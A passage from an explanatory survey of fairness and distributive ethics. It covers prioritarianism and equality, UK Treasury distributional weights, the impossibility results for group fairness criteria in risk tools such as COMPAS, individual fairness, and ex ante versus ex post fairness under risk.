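|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rick at 70, before the change | 50 | 100 | 70 | 390 | 25.44 |
| Rick at 70, after the change | 54 | 90 | 70 | 392 | 25.20 |
| Rick at 10, before the change | 50 | 100 | 10 | 230 | 20.23 |
| Rick at 10, after the change | 54 | 90 | 10 | 228 | 20.00 |

When Rick is at 70, Able is the worst off, so Able's gain of 4 counts three times and outweighs Baker's loss of 10. When Rick is at 10, Able is second from the bottom, so the same gain counts only twice and doesn't outweigh the loss. Whether the change is an improvement therefore depends on Rick, even if he died in ancient Egypt or lives on Mars. The sum of square roots falls by about 0.24 in both cases. A stronger priority, such as −1/w, would make the change an improvement in both.

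Separability also has a practical advantage, because a decision-maker can ignore everyone a choice is certain not to affect. The legal scholar Matthew Adler defends it by considering what gives a person a claim to an improvement. The size of the gain and the person's current level of well-being both seem relevant. If someone is miserable because others are doing better, their level of well-being already includes that misery, and Adler finds it hard to see why the comparison should count again.

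Temkin thinks the comparison should sometimes count. In his example, space travellers can divert a mineral-rich asteroid to a planet whose inhabitants would benefit from it. These inhabitants might be much better or much worse off than people on all the other planets, but their own level and the benefit to them are the same either way. Temkin believes the travellers should be willing to make a larger personal sacrifice if the inhabitants are worse off than everyone else. Separability rules this out, because the asteroid doesn't affect the other planets.

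Prioritarians can answer that, when the inhabitants are relatively well off, we regret that the asteroid can't go to someone who needs it more. This regret may explain why the two cases feel different, but it doesn't justify a difference in how much the travellers should sacrifice, because they can't send the asteroid elsewhere in either case. A prioritarian has to reject Temkin's judgement about the sacrifice. An egalitarian could keep it and avoid the problem of ancient Egypt by comparing only people who are alive at the same time. But the verdict on Able and Baker would still depend on how people were doing on Mars.

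### Priority rewritten as equality

Broome's rewriting of the sum of square roots as total well-being minus a measure of inequality's badness is an instance of a more general result, the *Decomposition Theorem*. It covers every ranking that satisfies anonymity, the Pareto conditions, the Pigou-Dalton principle and continuity. Any such ranking can take the form

total well-being − I

where I is a measure of inequality.

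One way to find I uses the equally distributed equivalent. Multiplying this level of well-being by the number of people gives a score that ranks outcomes exactly as the original formula does, and I is total well-being minus that score. I is zero when everyone is at the same level, and it falls with every Pigou-Dalton transfer, because the transfer raises the equivalent level without changing the total.

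In Nagel's case, the function −1/w gives equivalent levels of about 13.33 for the city and 13.24 for the suburb. Doubling these gives scores of 26.67 and 26.47. The city's score can also be written as its total of 30 minus 3.33 for inequality, and the suburb's as 34 minus 7.53. One family might choose the city because benefits to a child at a low level matter more, and another because the suburb's higher total doesn't justify its greater inequality. If they use these formulas, the two families will also agree in every other case.

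The theorem does not imply that every egalitarian is a prioritarian. Total well-being multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient can also be written as a total minus a measure of inequality, but that ranking violates separability. A prioritarian ranking is separable however it is written, so it still fails the strict test for a distribution-level value. But the test applies to rankings, and someone who cares about equality for its own sake can have a separable ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the economist Marc Fleurbaey (2015) on the possibility of justifying a prioritarian ranking on egalitarian grounds.

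Broome (2015), by contrast, questions whether prioritarianism is distinct from utilitarianism. Suppose a prioritarian adds up the square roots of people's well-being. A utilitarian could treat those square roots as the true measure of well-being and add up the same numbers. On the original scale, a rise from 9 to 16 is a gain of 7 and a rise from 25 to 36 is a gain of 11. On the new scale, each is a gain of 1, so the person at the lower level no longer needs special priority.

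Prioritarians reply that we have to decide how large a benefit is before deciding how much it matters. Parfit does this by treating every unit as an equal benefit. If there are facts about how large benefits are, prioritarians and utilitarians disagree about how to weigh those benefits. Without such facts, nothing determines how much of the curve in g reflects well-being rather than priority. Any attempt to infer g from people's choices between risky prospects has the same problem, and prioritarians also disagree about how to rank such prospects.

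The difference between equality and priority is clearest in people's reasons. Temkin points out that some egalitarians feel guilt or shame at being better off than others. A well-off prioritarian can regret that others are badly off and that nobody is doing enough for them, but their only possible regret about their own level of well-being is that it isn't higher.

### Weights in government appraisal

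Governments face a version of this question when they add up the costs and benefits of a policy. If officials count every pound equally, a gain of £1,000 has the same value whether it goes to a poor household or a rich one. Distributional weights change this. The formula in HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to appraising spending proposals, is

weight = (national median income / group's median income)^1.3

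where officials first adjust household incomes for size and composition. A group with half the national median income gets a weight of about 2.46, and a group with twice the median gets about 0.41. A gain of £1,000 then counts as about £2,460 for the poorer group and £410 for the richer one. Officials who use the weights must also present the unweighted figures.

The formula compares each group with the country as a whole, but the ratio between the two groups' weights depends only on their own incomes, because the national median is a common factor in every weight. If the median rose by 10%, both weights would rise by about 13%, and a pound for the poorer group would still count about six times as much as a pound for the richer one. In this respect the formula resembles priority more than equality, although the median does matter when officials compare weighted benefits with unweighted costs.

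HM Treasury justifies the weights by the diminishing marginal utility of income, the principle that an extra pound is worth less to people the more they have. The 1.3 is its estimate of how quickly this value falls. It does not present the weights as a form of priority, and a utilitarian could accept its reasoning, which gives equal weight to equal gains in well-being.

Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), an independent report for the Treasury, describes the same 1.3 as a measure of inequality aversion. Either description can fit, because weights on money depend both on how income affects well-being and on how much priority the worse off receive. If well-being is the logarithm of income, a utilitarian ranks outcomes by the sum of those logarithms. If well-being is instead the square root of income and a prioritarian sums the logarithms of well-being, each person's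 term is half the logarithm of their income, so the ranking is the same. The report's technical annexes separate the curvature that comes from well-being from any additional curvature, which they associate with prioritarianism.

The evidence for the exponent also mixes facts about well-being with views about fairness. One estimate, based on surveys of how life satisfaction changes with income in Britain, is about 1.32. Another, based on UK income tax, is about 1.5, assuming that the tax system takes an equal amount of utility from every taxpayer. For example, if someone pays 30% of their income in tax and 40% on the next pound, the exponent under that assumption is about 1.43. The survey estimate is closer to a fact about well-being, but the tax estimate may also reflect voters' views about fairness. UK insurance purchases suggest an exponent of about 2.19, but they are mainly evidence of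 how people treat risks to themselves.

Freeman and Groom recommended in June 2026 that the Treasury lower the exponent for distributional weights to 1.25 and raise the corresponding figure for comparing present and future consumption from 1 to 1.25. They accept that inequality between people and inequality over time are conceptually different, but prefer a single number for simplicity. The lower exponent would make little difference to the weights. A group with half the median income would have a weight of 2.38 instead of 2.46.

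Circular A-4 is the US Office of Management and Budget's guidance to federal agencies on analysing regulations. A November 2023 revision allowed agencies to use distributional weights. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) explains that these weights were based on the marginal utility of income. The economist Kenkel had objected that the draft departed in important ways from standard benefit-cost analysis, which is concerned with efficiency. The revised circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024, but *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the Office rescinded it in February 2025. The 2003 version, which does not offer these weights, replaced it.

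## What does fairness between groups require, and why do its criteria conflict?

Fairness between groups depends on how people are divided into groups as well as how outcomes are distributed, and usually on a further fact about each person. For example, if a bank rejects more applicants from one group than from another, many people would want to know how many in each group would have repaid the loan.

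Group fairness criteria, which require some statistic to be equal across groups, pass the strict test of a distribution-level value. Suppose a bank has ten applicants from each of two groups. Approving one more person in the first group narrows the gap in approvals if the bank has already approved three people in that group and five in the second, but widens it if those numbers are reversed. A sum of separate terms for each person can't capture this difference, because the extra approval would change the sum by the same amount in both cases.

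### Four criteria

Let G be a person's group, a or b. Let Y be the true outcome, which is 1 if the predicted event happens, such as a new offence, and 0 if it doesn't. Let D be the decision, which is 1 if the person gets a positive prediction and 0 otherwise. Then P(D = 1 | G = a) is the share of people in group a who get a positive prediction.

*Demographic parity*, or statistical parity, requires the same share of positive decisions in each group:

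P(D = 1 | G = a) = P(D = 1 | G = b)

This condition doesn't involve the true outcomes, Y, so anyone can check it without knowing them. But a perfect predictor violates it whenever the groups' base rates differ.

*Equalized odds* requires equal error rates. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with Y = 0 who nevertheless get a positive prediction, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of people with Y = 1 who don't get one. Both rates are equal across groups if, for y = 0 and for y = 1,

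P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = b)

*Predictive parity* requires positive predictions to be equally reliable. The share of them that turn out to be correct is the positive predictive value (PPV), and the condition is

P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = b)

*Calibration within groups* applies to a risk score S between 0 and 1 instead of a yes-or-no decision. Among people with a score of 0.8, for example, 80% of each group must have the predicted outcome. For every score s,

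P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b) = s

A weaker version drops the final "= s", so a score of 0.8 could correspond to a rate of 70%, as long as it did in both groups. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) measures how far scores depart from this condition by the gap between the groups' actual rates at each score.

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) sorts most group fairness criteria into three families. *Independence* compares decisions across whole groups, as demographic parity does. *Separation* compares people with the same true outcome, as equalized odds does. *Sufficiency* compares people with the same prediction. Predictive parity and calibration belong to this last family or are close to it.

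### The dispute over COMPAS

Much of the current debate began with COMPAS, a tool that many US courts use in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. It estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending from a questionnaire that covers matters such as prior arrests, employment and housing, but not race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk label. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely than Black ones to have a low-risk label.

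Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied to ProPublica that its high-risk label was equally reliable for both races, and Flores and colleagues replied that the scores were calibrated. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) examined ProPublica's data on 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants from Broward County and found support for both sides. COMPAS was approximately calibrated, and it satisfied predictive parity when the threshold for high risk was 4 or more on its ten-point scale. But the error rates were unequal wherever she set the threshold.

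The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about which statistic mattered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* notes that both can appeal to the principle of treating like cases alike. One side can count defendants who don't go on to reoffend as alike, and conclude that they should have the same chance of a high-risk label, while the other can count defendants with the same score as alike, and conclude that they should be equally likely to reoffend.

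### Why the criteria conflict

A short calculation shows why COMPAS could not satisfy both sides. In a group of N people with base rate p, pN people reoffend. If the tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them as high-risk, it makes pN(1 − FNR) correct flags. Since a share PPV of all its flags is correct, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken flags for every correct one. Dividing the number of mistaken flags by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives

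FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If PPV and FNR are the same in both groups, the last two factors are the same too. The first factor, the odds of reoffending, differs whenever the base rates differ. Suppose PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in two groups of 100 people each, with base rates of 50% and 30%.

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Correct flags | 40 | 24 |
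| Mistaken flags | 10 | 6 |
| People who don't reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 8.6% |

Changing the tool to equalize the two groups' FPRs would make another statistic unequal. If group b's FPR rose to 20% while its FNR stayed the same, the tool would make 14 mistaken flags for 24 correct ones, and its PPV for that group would fall to about 63%. If group a's FPR fell to 8.6% while its PPV stayed at 80%, its FNR would have to rise to about 66%, so the tool would miss about two-thirds of the people in that group who reoffend.

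In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. If PPV and FNR were equal across the two groups, the FPR would have to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual gap was larger because the FNR was lower for Black defendants, which raises the last factor in the formula.

These differences matter when a high-risk label leads to a harsher penalty. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives the maximum sentence to everyone with that label and the minimum to everyone else. Among people who would not reoffend, the average sentences of the two groups then differ by the gap between the maximum and minimum multiplied by the gap in FPR. In the example above, if the maximum were twelve months longer than the minimum, people in group a who would not reoffend would serve about 1.4 months more on average than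 their counterparts in group b.

### The impossibility results

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered calibration within groups and two "balance" conditions, which require the average score to be the same in each group for people with Y = 1 and for people with Y = 0. The balance conditions extend the idea of equal error rates from decisions to scores.

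*The Ideals Program in Algorithmic Fairness* (Stewart, 2024) gives a six-person example of the conflict. Three people in one group each score 2/3, and two of them have the predicted outcome. Three people in the other group each score 1/3, and one of them has it. The scores are calibrated, but the average score among people without the outcome is 2/3 in the first group and 1/3 in the second.

To see why this conflict is general, let u be the average score of people with Y = 1 and v the average score of people with Y = 0, and suppose that each is the same in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

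p = pu + (1 − p)v

must hold in both groups. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, this gives 0.5 = 0.5u + 0.5v and 0.3 = 0.3u + 0.7v. The only solution is u = 1 and v = 0, which is perfect prediction. The same holds for any two different base rates.

All three conditions can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. When base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score satisfies all three, although such a score is useless for telling people apart. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can nearly satisfy all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. Their result applies however the scores are produced, including by a human expert.

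Chouldechova's formula gives the same two exceptions for yes-or-no decisions, plus a third that few real tools could meet, in which the tool never flags anyone by mistake. FPR is then zero and PPV is one in both groups, and FNR can be equal as well. For example, a tool that flags exactly half of the people in each group who will reoffend, and nobody else, satisfies predictive parity and equalized odds even though it misses the other half.

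Demographic parity conflicts with equalized odds for a different reason. The share of a group that gets a positive decision is p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR, where p is the group's base rate. If two groups have equal error rates but different base rates, their shares are equal only if 1 − FNR = FPR, which means that people with Y = 1 are no more likely to get a positive decision than people with Y = 0.

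Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, illustrate this with two groups of mortgage applicants. In one group 10% repay on time, and in the other 33% do. The bank can satisfy both criteria by preselecting, in each group, 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who wouldn't, but this is no better than choosing applicants at random.

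In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) extend the conflict to every pair of the three families when base rates differ. Only a perfect score satisfies both separation and sufficiency, and no score satisfies both independence and sufficiency. They also point out that researchers studying educational and employment tests had found similar conflicts by the 1970s.

### Longer checklists and changing behaviour

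The main theorem in *The Pokémon Theorem* covers fairness criteria that compare groups' averages for some function of the features a predictor uses, such as income or prior arrests. One such function is whether the predictor would approve someone with those features. If the groups' features have different distributions, then satisfying every criterion on any finite list always leaves some other criterion unsatisfied.

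Suppose one group has two people with incomes of 20 and 40, and another has two people with incomes of 30 each. Their average incomes are equal, but the averages of their squared incomes are 1,000 and 900. We could find groups that match on both averages but differ in the average of the cubes, and so on. Matsui Smola and Smola show that adding well-chosen criteria reduces the largest difference that could remain, under some assumptions about the data, but never guarantees that no difference remains.

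Unlike the earlier results, this one applies even when base rates are equal. However, it counts every difference between groups in the average of a function of the features as a violated criterion, and many of these differences may have nothing to do with fairness. The theorem shows that a finite checklist cannot prove that two groups have identical data. Whether such a checklist can still certify fairness depends on which differences matter morally, and advocates of the various criteria disagree about that.

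All of these results take people's behaviour as given. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) studies a model in which people choose how to behave partly based on how an institution will classify them. The institution first changes some decisions at random to make error rates equal across groups. It then adjusts the penalties or rewards attached to those decisions until both groups behave the same way. For example, if 50% of one group and 30% of the other break a rule, changing the fines might bring both groups to the same rate. The base rates are then equal, so equalized odds and predictive parity can hold together.

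The drawback is that people who receive the same classification may face different consequences, such as a larger fine, depending on their group. Penn and Patty compare this with means-tested benefits and penalties that rise with income, which many institutions already use. They also identify circumstances in which both criteria can hold with equal consequences, although this is not possible in general. The method works only if people can change the outcome, so it would not help with a test for an inherited disease.

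### Coins and rooms

If fairness doesn't require some of the conflicting criteria, the impossibility results don't make unfairness inevitable. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden (2021) argues that fairness doesn't require ten of the eleven criteria he considers, the exception being calibration within groups.

In Hedden's example, each person gets a coin at random and then goes to one of two rooms, also at random. The coins are biased, and each has a label showing its chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses the labels to predict who will get heads. It gives a person with a 0.75 coin a score of 0.75 and predicts heads whenever the score is above 0.5. He considers this perfectly fair, since the scores don't depend on the rooms and are based on the best possible evidence about each coin.

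Suppose room A has twelve people with coins labeled 0.75 and eight with coins labeled 0.125, while room B has ten with coins labeled 0.6 and ten with coins labeled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as labeled, ten of the twenty people in each room get heads.

| Statistic | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 40% |
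| False-negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.6875 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.3125 | 0.48 |

The scores are calibrated in both rooms and the base rates are equal, but demographic parity, equalized odds, predictive parity and both balance conditions fail. They fail because room A has clearer cases. A coin with a bias of 0.125 is easier to predict than one with a bias of 0.4, so the algorithm makes fewer mistakes in room A. The example also shows that calibrated scores can violate predictive parity once someone converts them into yes-or-no predictions.

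Hedden's conclusion concerns only whether a prediction is unfair to individuals because of their group membership. He treats the fairness of decisions based on that prediction as a separate question. He accepts that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, for instance because they may reveal that an algorithm relies on a proxy for race. He also thinks calibration is probably not enough for fairness. He suggests that when a calibrated algorithm leads to unjust results, it may be better to change how people use its predictions, or the social conditions behind them, than to change the algorithm.

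### Replies to Hedden

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues object in *People are not coins* (2022) that the label on a coin describes that coin alone. We could establish its bias by tossing it many times. But we cannot release a defendant repeatedly to see how often they reoffend, so tools like COMPAS rely on data about other people. This raises a moral objection that doesn't apply to coins, because people have some claim to be treated as individuals. Predictions based on other people's behaviour may therefore have to meet further conditions, such as equalized odds, to be fair.

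Hedden gives a partial answer in a second version of his example. It replaces the coins with any behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan, and assumes that each person's score matches their own probability of that behaviour. If we send these people to two rooms at random, the error rates may differ between the rooms, but it is hard to see how the algorithm could be unfair to anyone because of their room. The scores in this version can draw on data about other people, but they must be right for each person, which such data rarely guarantee.

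Other critics think the choice of rooms leaves out what makes group fairness important. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone think a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. They hold that injustice in a group's past can give us reasons to care about accuracy that would not exist in every possible world. The philosopher David Grant argues that disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes, so a poor person who would repay a loan may be unable to show it. Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness".

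Hedden acknowledges that race is unlike a randomly assigned room. He replies that one fair case that violates a criterion is enough to show that the criterion isn't necessary for fairness. This is correct if "necessary" means necessary in every possible case. But Lazar and Stone can accept his coin example and still hold that unequal accuracy is unfair in societies with a history of racial injustice. The example doesn't show that courts should ignore COMPAS's error rates.

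Another criticism targets calibration, the one criterion that the example doesn't rule out. Its defenders say that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for members of different groups. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, replies that each person belongs to many groups. A score may be calibrated for men and women but not for younger and older people. If a young woman has a score of 0.8, a judge can't tell from calibration by sex whether to rely on the rate among women, among young people or among young women. This is the *reference class problem*, a long-standing difficulty in applying probabilities about groups to individuals.

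Calibration in every possible group would solve the problem, but only a perfect predictor can achieve it. Suppose 100 people have a score of 0.8 and 80 of them reoffend. The other 20 form a group in which everyone has a score of 0.8 but nobody reoffends. One could require calibration only for socially important groups, but would then have to justify choosing them. Hu thinks the same difficulty affects any attempt to derive fairness to individuals from a statistic about groups.

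*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* also rejects calibration as a necessary condition for fairness, by comparing algorithms with ordinary hiring. We don't usually conclude that a hiring process is unfairly biased just because its assessments aren't calibrated across groups, and it is hard to see why an algorithm should meet a stricter standard. A defender of calibration could reply that we should judge hiring more strictly.

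The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposes *base rate tracking*, which requires differences between groups' average scores to match the differences between their base rates. Calibrated scores always satisfy this condition, because each group's average score then equals its base rate. In the coin example, both are 0.5 in each room. Eva argues that giving two groups the same average risk score is unfair when one of them actually poses a greater risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a possible counterexample. Airports screen every passenger's bags even though some passengers pose less risk, and many people consider that fair.

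What happens after a prediction also affects which errors seem unfair. A high FPR harms a group if a high-risk label leads to prison, but may benefit the group if the label leads to useful services. The philosopher Robert Long argues that when mistakes harm one group more than another, decision-makers should use different thresholds for the groups. This would leave the scores unchanged, so it is compatible with Hedden's view that predictions and decisions need separate standards.

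### Fairness to individuals

Statistics about groups can also conceal unfairness to individuals. A bank could satisfy demographic parity by approving 30% of applicants in each group while choosing the most creditworthy people in one group and people at random in the other. A strong applicant in the second group would have good reason to complain.

Dwork and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, propose *individual fairness* as an alternative. It requires a decision-maker to treat people similarly if they are similar with respect to the task. Suppose that d(x, y) measures how different two people x and y are for this purpose, and that M(x) and M(y) are the probabilities of each decision for them. The condition is

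distance between M(x) and M(y) ≤ d(x, y)

If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart on the similarity measure, for example, their chances of approval can differ by at most 10 percentage points. The condition compares probabilities because the bank may decide at random. It leads to demographic parity if the two groups contain similar enough people by this measure, but otherwise approval rates can differ.

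Individual fairness doesn't require dividing applicants into groups, but it still depends on how the bank treats other people. To judge whether one applicant's chance of approval is fair, we have to compare it with the chances of similar applicants.

The main difficulty is choosing d. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) notes that someone has to define similarity for each task, and that people who are similar for one purpose may not be similar for another. If a bank compares applicants by income, it will treat two people differently when one earns less because of past discrimination. If it adjusts for that discrimination, the two may count as similar. The condition also barely limits how a bank treats people who are far apart, so the bank could give a strong applicant no better chance than a much weaker one.

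Group criteria become closer to individual criteria if we apply them to every possible way of dividing people into groups. Stewart shows that a score satisfies the balance conditions for every such division if and only if everyone with the same true outcome has the same score. This is a form of treating like cases alike, where cases are alike if they have the same outcome. But it isn't enough for fairness, because it would allow a court to give everyone who will reoffend a lower risk score than everyone who won't.

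### Which criteria have legal force

In the United States, the fairness criterion with the clearest legal role is a loose form of demographic parity. The *four-fifths rule*, an employment guideline of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, compares the rates at which an employer selects applicants from different groups. If a protected group's rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, the gap is evidence of *disparate impact*, which occurs when a practice disproportionately harms a group even if nobody intends it to. An employer that hires 50% of applicants from one group and 35% from another has a ratio of 0.7, which is below the threshold. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, points out that the main US law against lending discrimination doesn't adopt this rule, although researchers often apply it outside employment. Ferrara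 (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, warns that comparing a single ratio with a fixed threshold can produce false alarms in small groups, where chance has a large effect. In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 directed federal agencies to give a low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. But Congress had written that liability into employment law in 1991, and an executive order cannot repeal a statute.

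## Should fairness be judged by people's chances or by how things turn out?

Most policies leave it uncertain how any one person will fare. One can judge the fairness of such a policy *ex ante*, by each person's chances of faring well or badly before the uncertainty resolves, or *ex post*, by the distribution of outcomes that results. The two approaches can disagree even when there are only two people and one good to give them.

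### A coin toss between equal claimants

Suppose two people have equal claims to a good that can't be divided, such as a donated kidney. We could give it to the first person or toss a coin. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the toss is better because it gives the second person a "fair shake".

If only outcomes count, the coin toss adds nothing. Let 1 stand for getting the good and 0 for going without. Giving the good to the first person leads to (1, 0), and the toss leads to (1, 0) or (0, 1), which are equally good under anonymity. According to Segal's *Randomization and Fairness Axioms and Objections*, the economist John Harsanyi made this argument. A lottery doesn't create an equal allocation, because one person still gets everything. Harsanyi also denied that a coin makes the choice morally easier, since the person who tosses it doesn't have to follow the result.

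Preferring the toss also conflicts with *state dominance*, the condition that one prospect is better than another if its outcome is better however the uncertainty resolves. Suppose someone values the toss enough that they would rather toss for a good worth 0.99 than give the first person a good worth 1. Giving the first person the good leads to a better outcome whichever way the coin lands. *Fairness and risk attitudes* concludes that, if Diamond is right, a social planner should sometimes violate state dominance.

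One could try to keep both judgements by counting unfairness as part of the outcome, so that someone passed over without a chance is worse off than someone who lost a fair toss. But this doesn't settle how to redescribe the outcomes, and *Fairness and risk attitudes* questions whether any redescription can capture Diamond's judgement without contradiction. Another option is to change the theory of risk. Segal and the economist Larry Epstein built a model that permits a strict preference for randomizing. A simple rule with this feature multiplies the two people's chances, so the toss scores 0.25 and the direct gift scores zero.

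### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Diamond was criticizing a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. The theorem relies on *expected utility theory*, which assigns a number, called a utility, to each outcome and ranks prospects by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. Harsanyi assumed that this theory applies both to each person's good and to overall good. He added *ex ante Pareto*, the principle that two prospects are equally good if they are equally good for everyone, and that one prospect is better than another if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. It follows from these assumptions that overall goodness is a sum of individual utilities, measured on suitable scales.

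*Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) derives the result using an example in which fruit is divided between Ann and Bob. Both like bananas most and coconuts least, so a banana is given a utility of 1 and a coconut 0. Suppose an apple is as good for Ann as a 60% chance of a banana and a 40% chance of a coconut, which gives it a utility of 0.6 for her. Suppose also that a strawberry, measured in the same way, has a utility of 0.5 for Bob.

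Now consider two ways of using a coin. It could decide whether both get the fruit they like (an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob) or both get coconuts. Or it could decide which of them gets the fruit they like while the other gets a coconut. Ann has an even chance of an apple either way, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry, so ex ante Pareto makes the two prospects equally good. If we set the value of two coconuts at zero, expected utility theory then implies that

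value of (apple, strawberry) = value of (apple, coconut) + value of (coconut, strawberry)

Overall value is therefore a weighted sum of people's utilities. When Bob is certain to get a coconut, ex ante Pareto makes overall value follow Ann's utility, so her apple contributes 0.6 times some weight. Bob's strawberry likewise contributes 0.5 times a weight. If both weights are one half, so that two bananas are worth 1, giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry is worth 0.55.

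An egalitarian will object to treating the two uses of the coin as equally good, because one is certain to leave somebody worse off than somebody else. A sum with one term per person fails the strict test for a distribution-level value. By the theorem, the egalitarian, like anyone else who ranks outcomes by a value that passes the test, must therefore give up either ex ante Pareto or expected utility theory for overall goodness.

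Prioritarian rankings also fail the strict test, so the theorem doesn't exclude them without a further premise. The economist Amartya Sen objected that Harsanyi's utilities need not measure well-being. If utility is the square root of well-being, for example, adding up utilities ranks two people with well-being of 5 each above one at 10 and one at zero, as a prioritarian would. To reach utilitarianism, Harsanyi needs *Bernoulli's hypothesis* that a prospect is better for someone exactly when it gives them more expected well-being.

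Broome finds Bernoulli's hypothesis implausible at first sight, because it makes an even chance of doubling one's well-being or losing all of it just as good as keeping what one has. But Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the theorem ties the right attitude to risk within a life to the right attitude to inequality between lives, whether or not the hypothesis is true. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, offer a different defence against Sen. They start with a utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes and prove that any observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must use a weighted version of the same sum.

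Harsanyi's result also depends on people agreeing about probabilities. Mongin and Pivato (2016) explain that ex ante and ex post criteria are compatible under risk, where the probabilities are given, but not under uncertainty, where they aren't. Suppose two people, each with a welfare of 50, bet against each other on the weather. The winner will end up at 75 and the loser at 20. If each is 90% confident of winning, each expects 69.5, so the bet is better by ex ante Pareto. But total welfare will fall from 100 to 95 whatever the weather, so for a utilitarian the bet is worse by state dominance. Even a utilitarian therefore has to choose between the two principles.

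### Three rules for prioritarians

Most of the debate about priority under risk assumes that the probabilities are given and that Bernoulli's hypothesis holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three prominent ways for a prioritarian to score a prospect. Here, E stands for an expected value, g for the prioritarian function, and ξ for an outcome's equally distributed equivalent.

- The *ex post rule* finds the prioritarian score of each possible outcome and takes the expected score: E[g(w₁) + … + g(wₙ)].
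- The *ex ante rule* finds each person's expected well-being, applies g to it and adds up the results: g(E[w₁]) + … + g(E[wₙ]).
- The *expected equally distributed equivalent rule* finds the equivalent level of each possible outcome and takes its expected value: E[ξ].

In the encyclopedia's example, one prospect gives Carlie and Dave an even chance of (80, 20) or (20, 80), and the other gives them (50, 50) for certain. If g is the square root, each unequal outcome scores √80 + √20, or 13.42, and the equal outcome scores 2√50, or 14.14. The ex post rule therefore ranks the certain prospect higher. The ex ante rule ranks the two prospects equally, because each person's expected level is 50 in both.

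| Prospect for Carlie and Dave | Ex post | Ex ante | Expected equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 50) for certain | 14.14 | 14.14 | 50 |
| Even chance of (80, 20) or (20, 80) | 13.42 | 14.14 | 45 |
| Even chance of (80, 80) or (20, 20) | 13.42 | 14.14 | 50 |
| (80, 20) for certain | 13.42 | 13.42 | 45 |

The second and fourth prospects reproduce Diamond's case, with 80 for the winner and 20 for the loser. The coin toss scores higher than favouring Carlie only under the ex ante rule. The second and third prospects differ in whether Carlie and Dave have the same outcome, and their scores differ only under the expected equivalent rule, so no rule distinguishes both pairs.

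### State dominance against ex ante Pareto

The disagreement over the sure (50, 50) would arise for any ranking of outcomes that satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle, whatever rule we use to extend the ranking to prospects.

1. Moving 30 units from the person at 80 to the person at 20 is a Pigou-Dalton transfer, so (50, 50) is better than both (80, 20) and (20, 80).
2. The sure (50, 50) therefore has the better outcome however the uncertainty resolves, and state dominance makes it the better prospect.
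3. Carlie's expected level is 50 in both prospects, and so is Dave's. By Bernoulli's hypothesis the prospects are equally good for each of them, and ex ante Pareto makes them equally good overall.

Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other. Dropping the part of ex ante Pareto that deals with equally good prospects would not remove the conflict. The equivalent level of (80, 20) is 45 under the square root, so (46, 46) is still the better outcome. State dominance then ranks a sure (46, 46) above the gamble, although the gamble gives both people a higher expected level. A different g might put the threshold closer to 50, but if the ranking is continuous, some equal level below 50 always produces the conflict.

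Utilitarians avoid this conflict because they regard (80, 20) and (50, 50) as equally good, so they reject the first step. The ex post rule keeps state dominance and gives up ex ante Pareto, and the ex ante rule does the reverse. The ex ante rule even ranks the gamble above a sure (49, 49), although both of the gamble's possible outcomes are worse.

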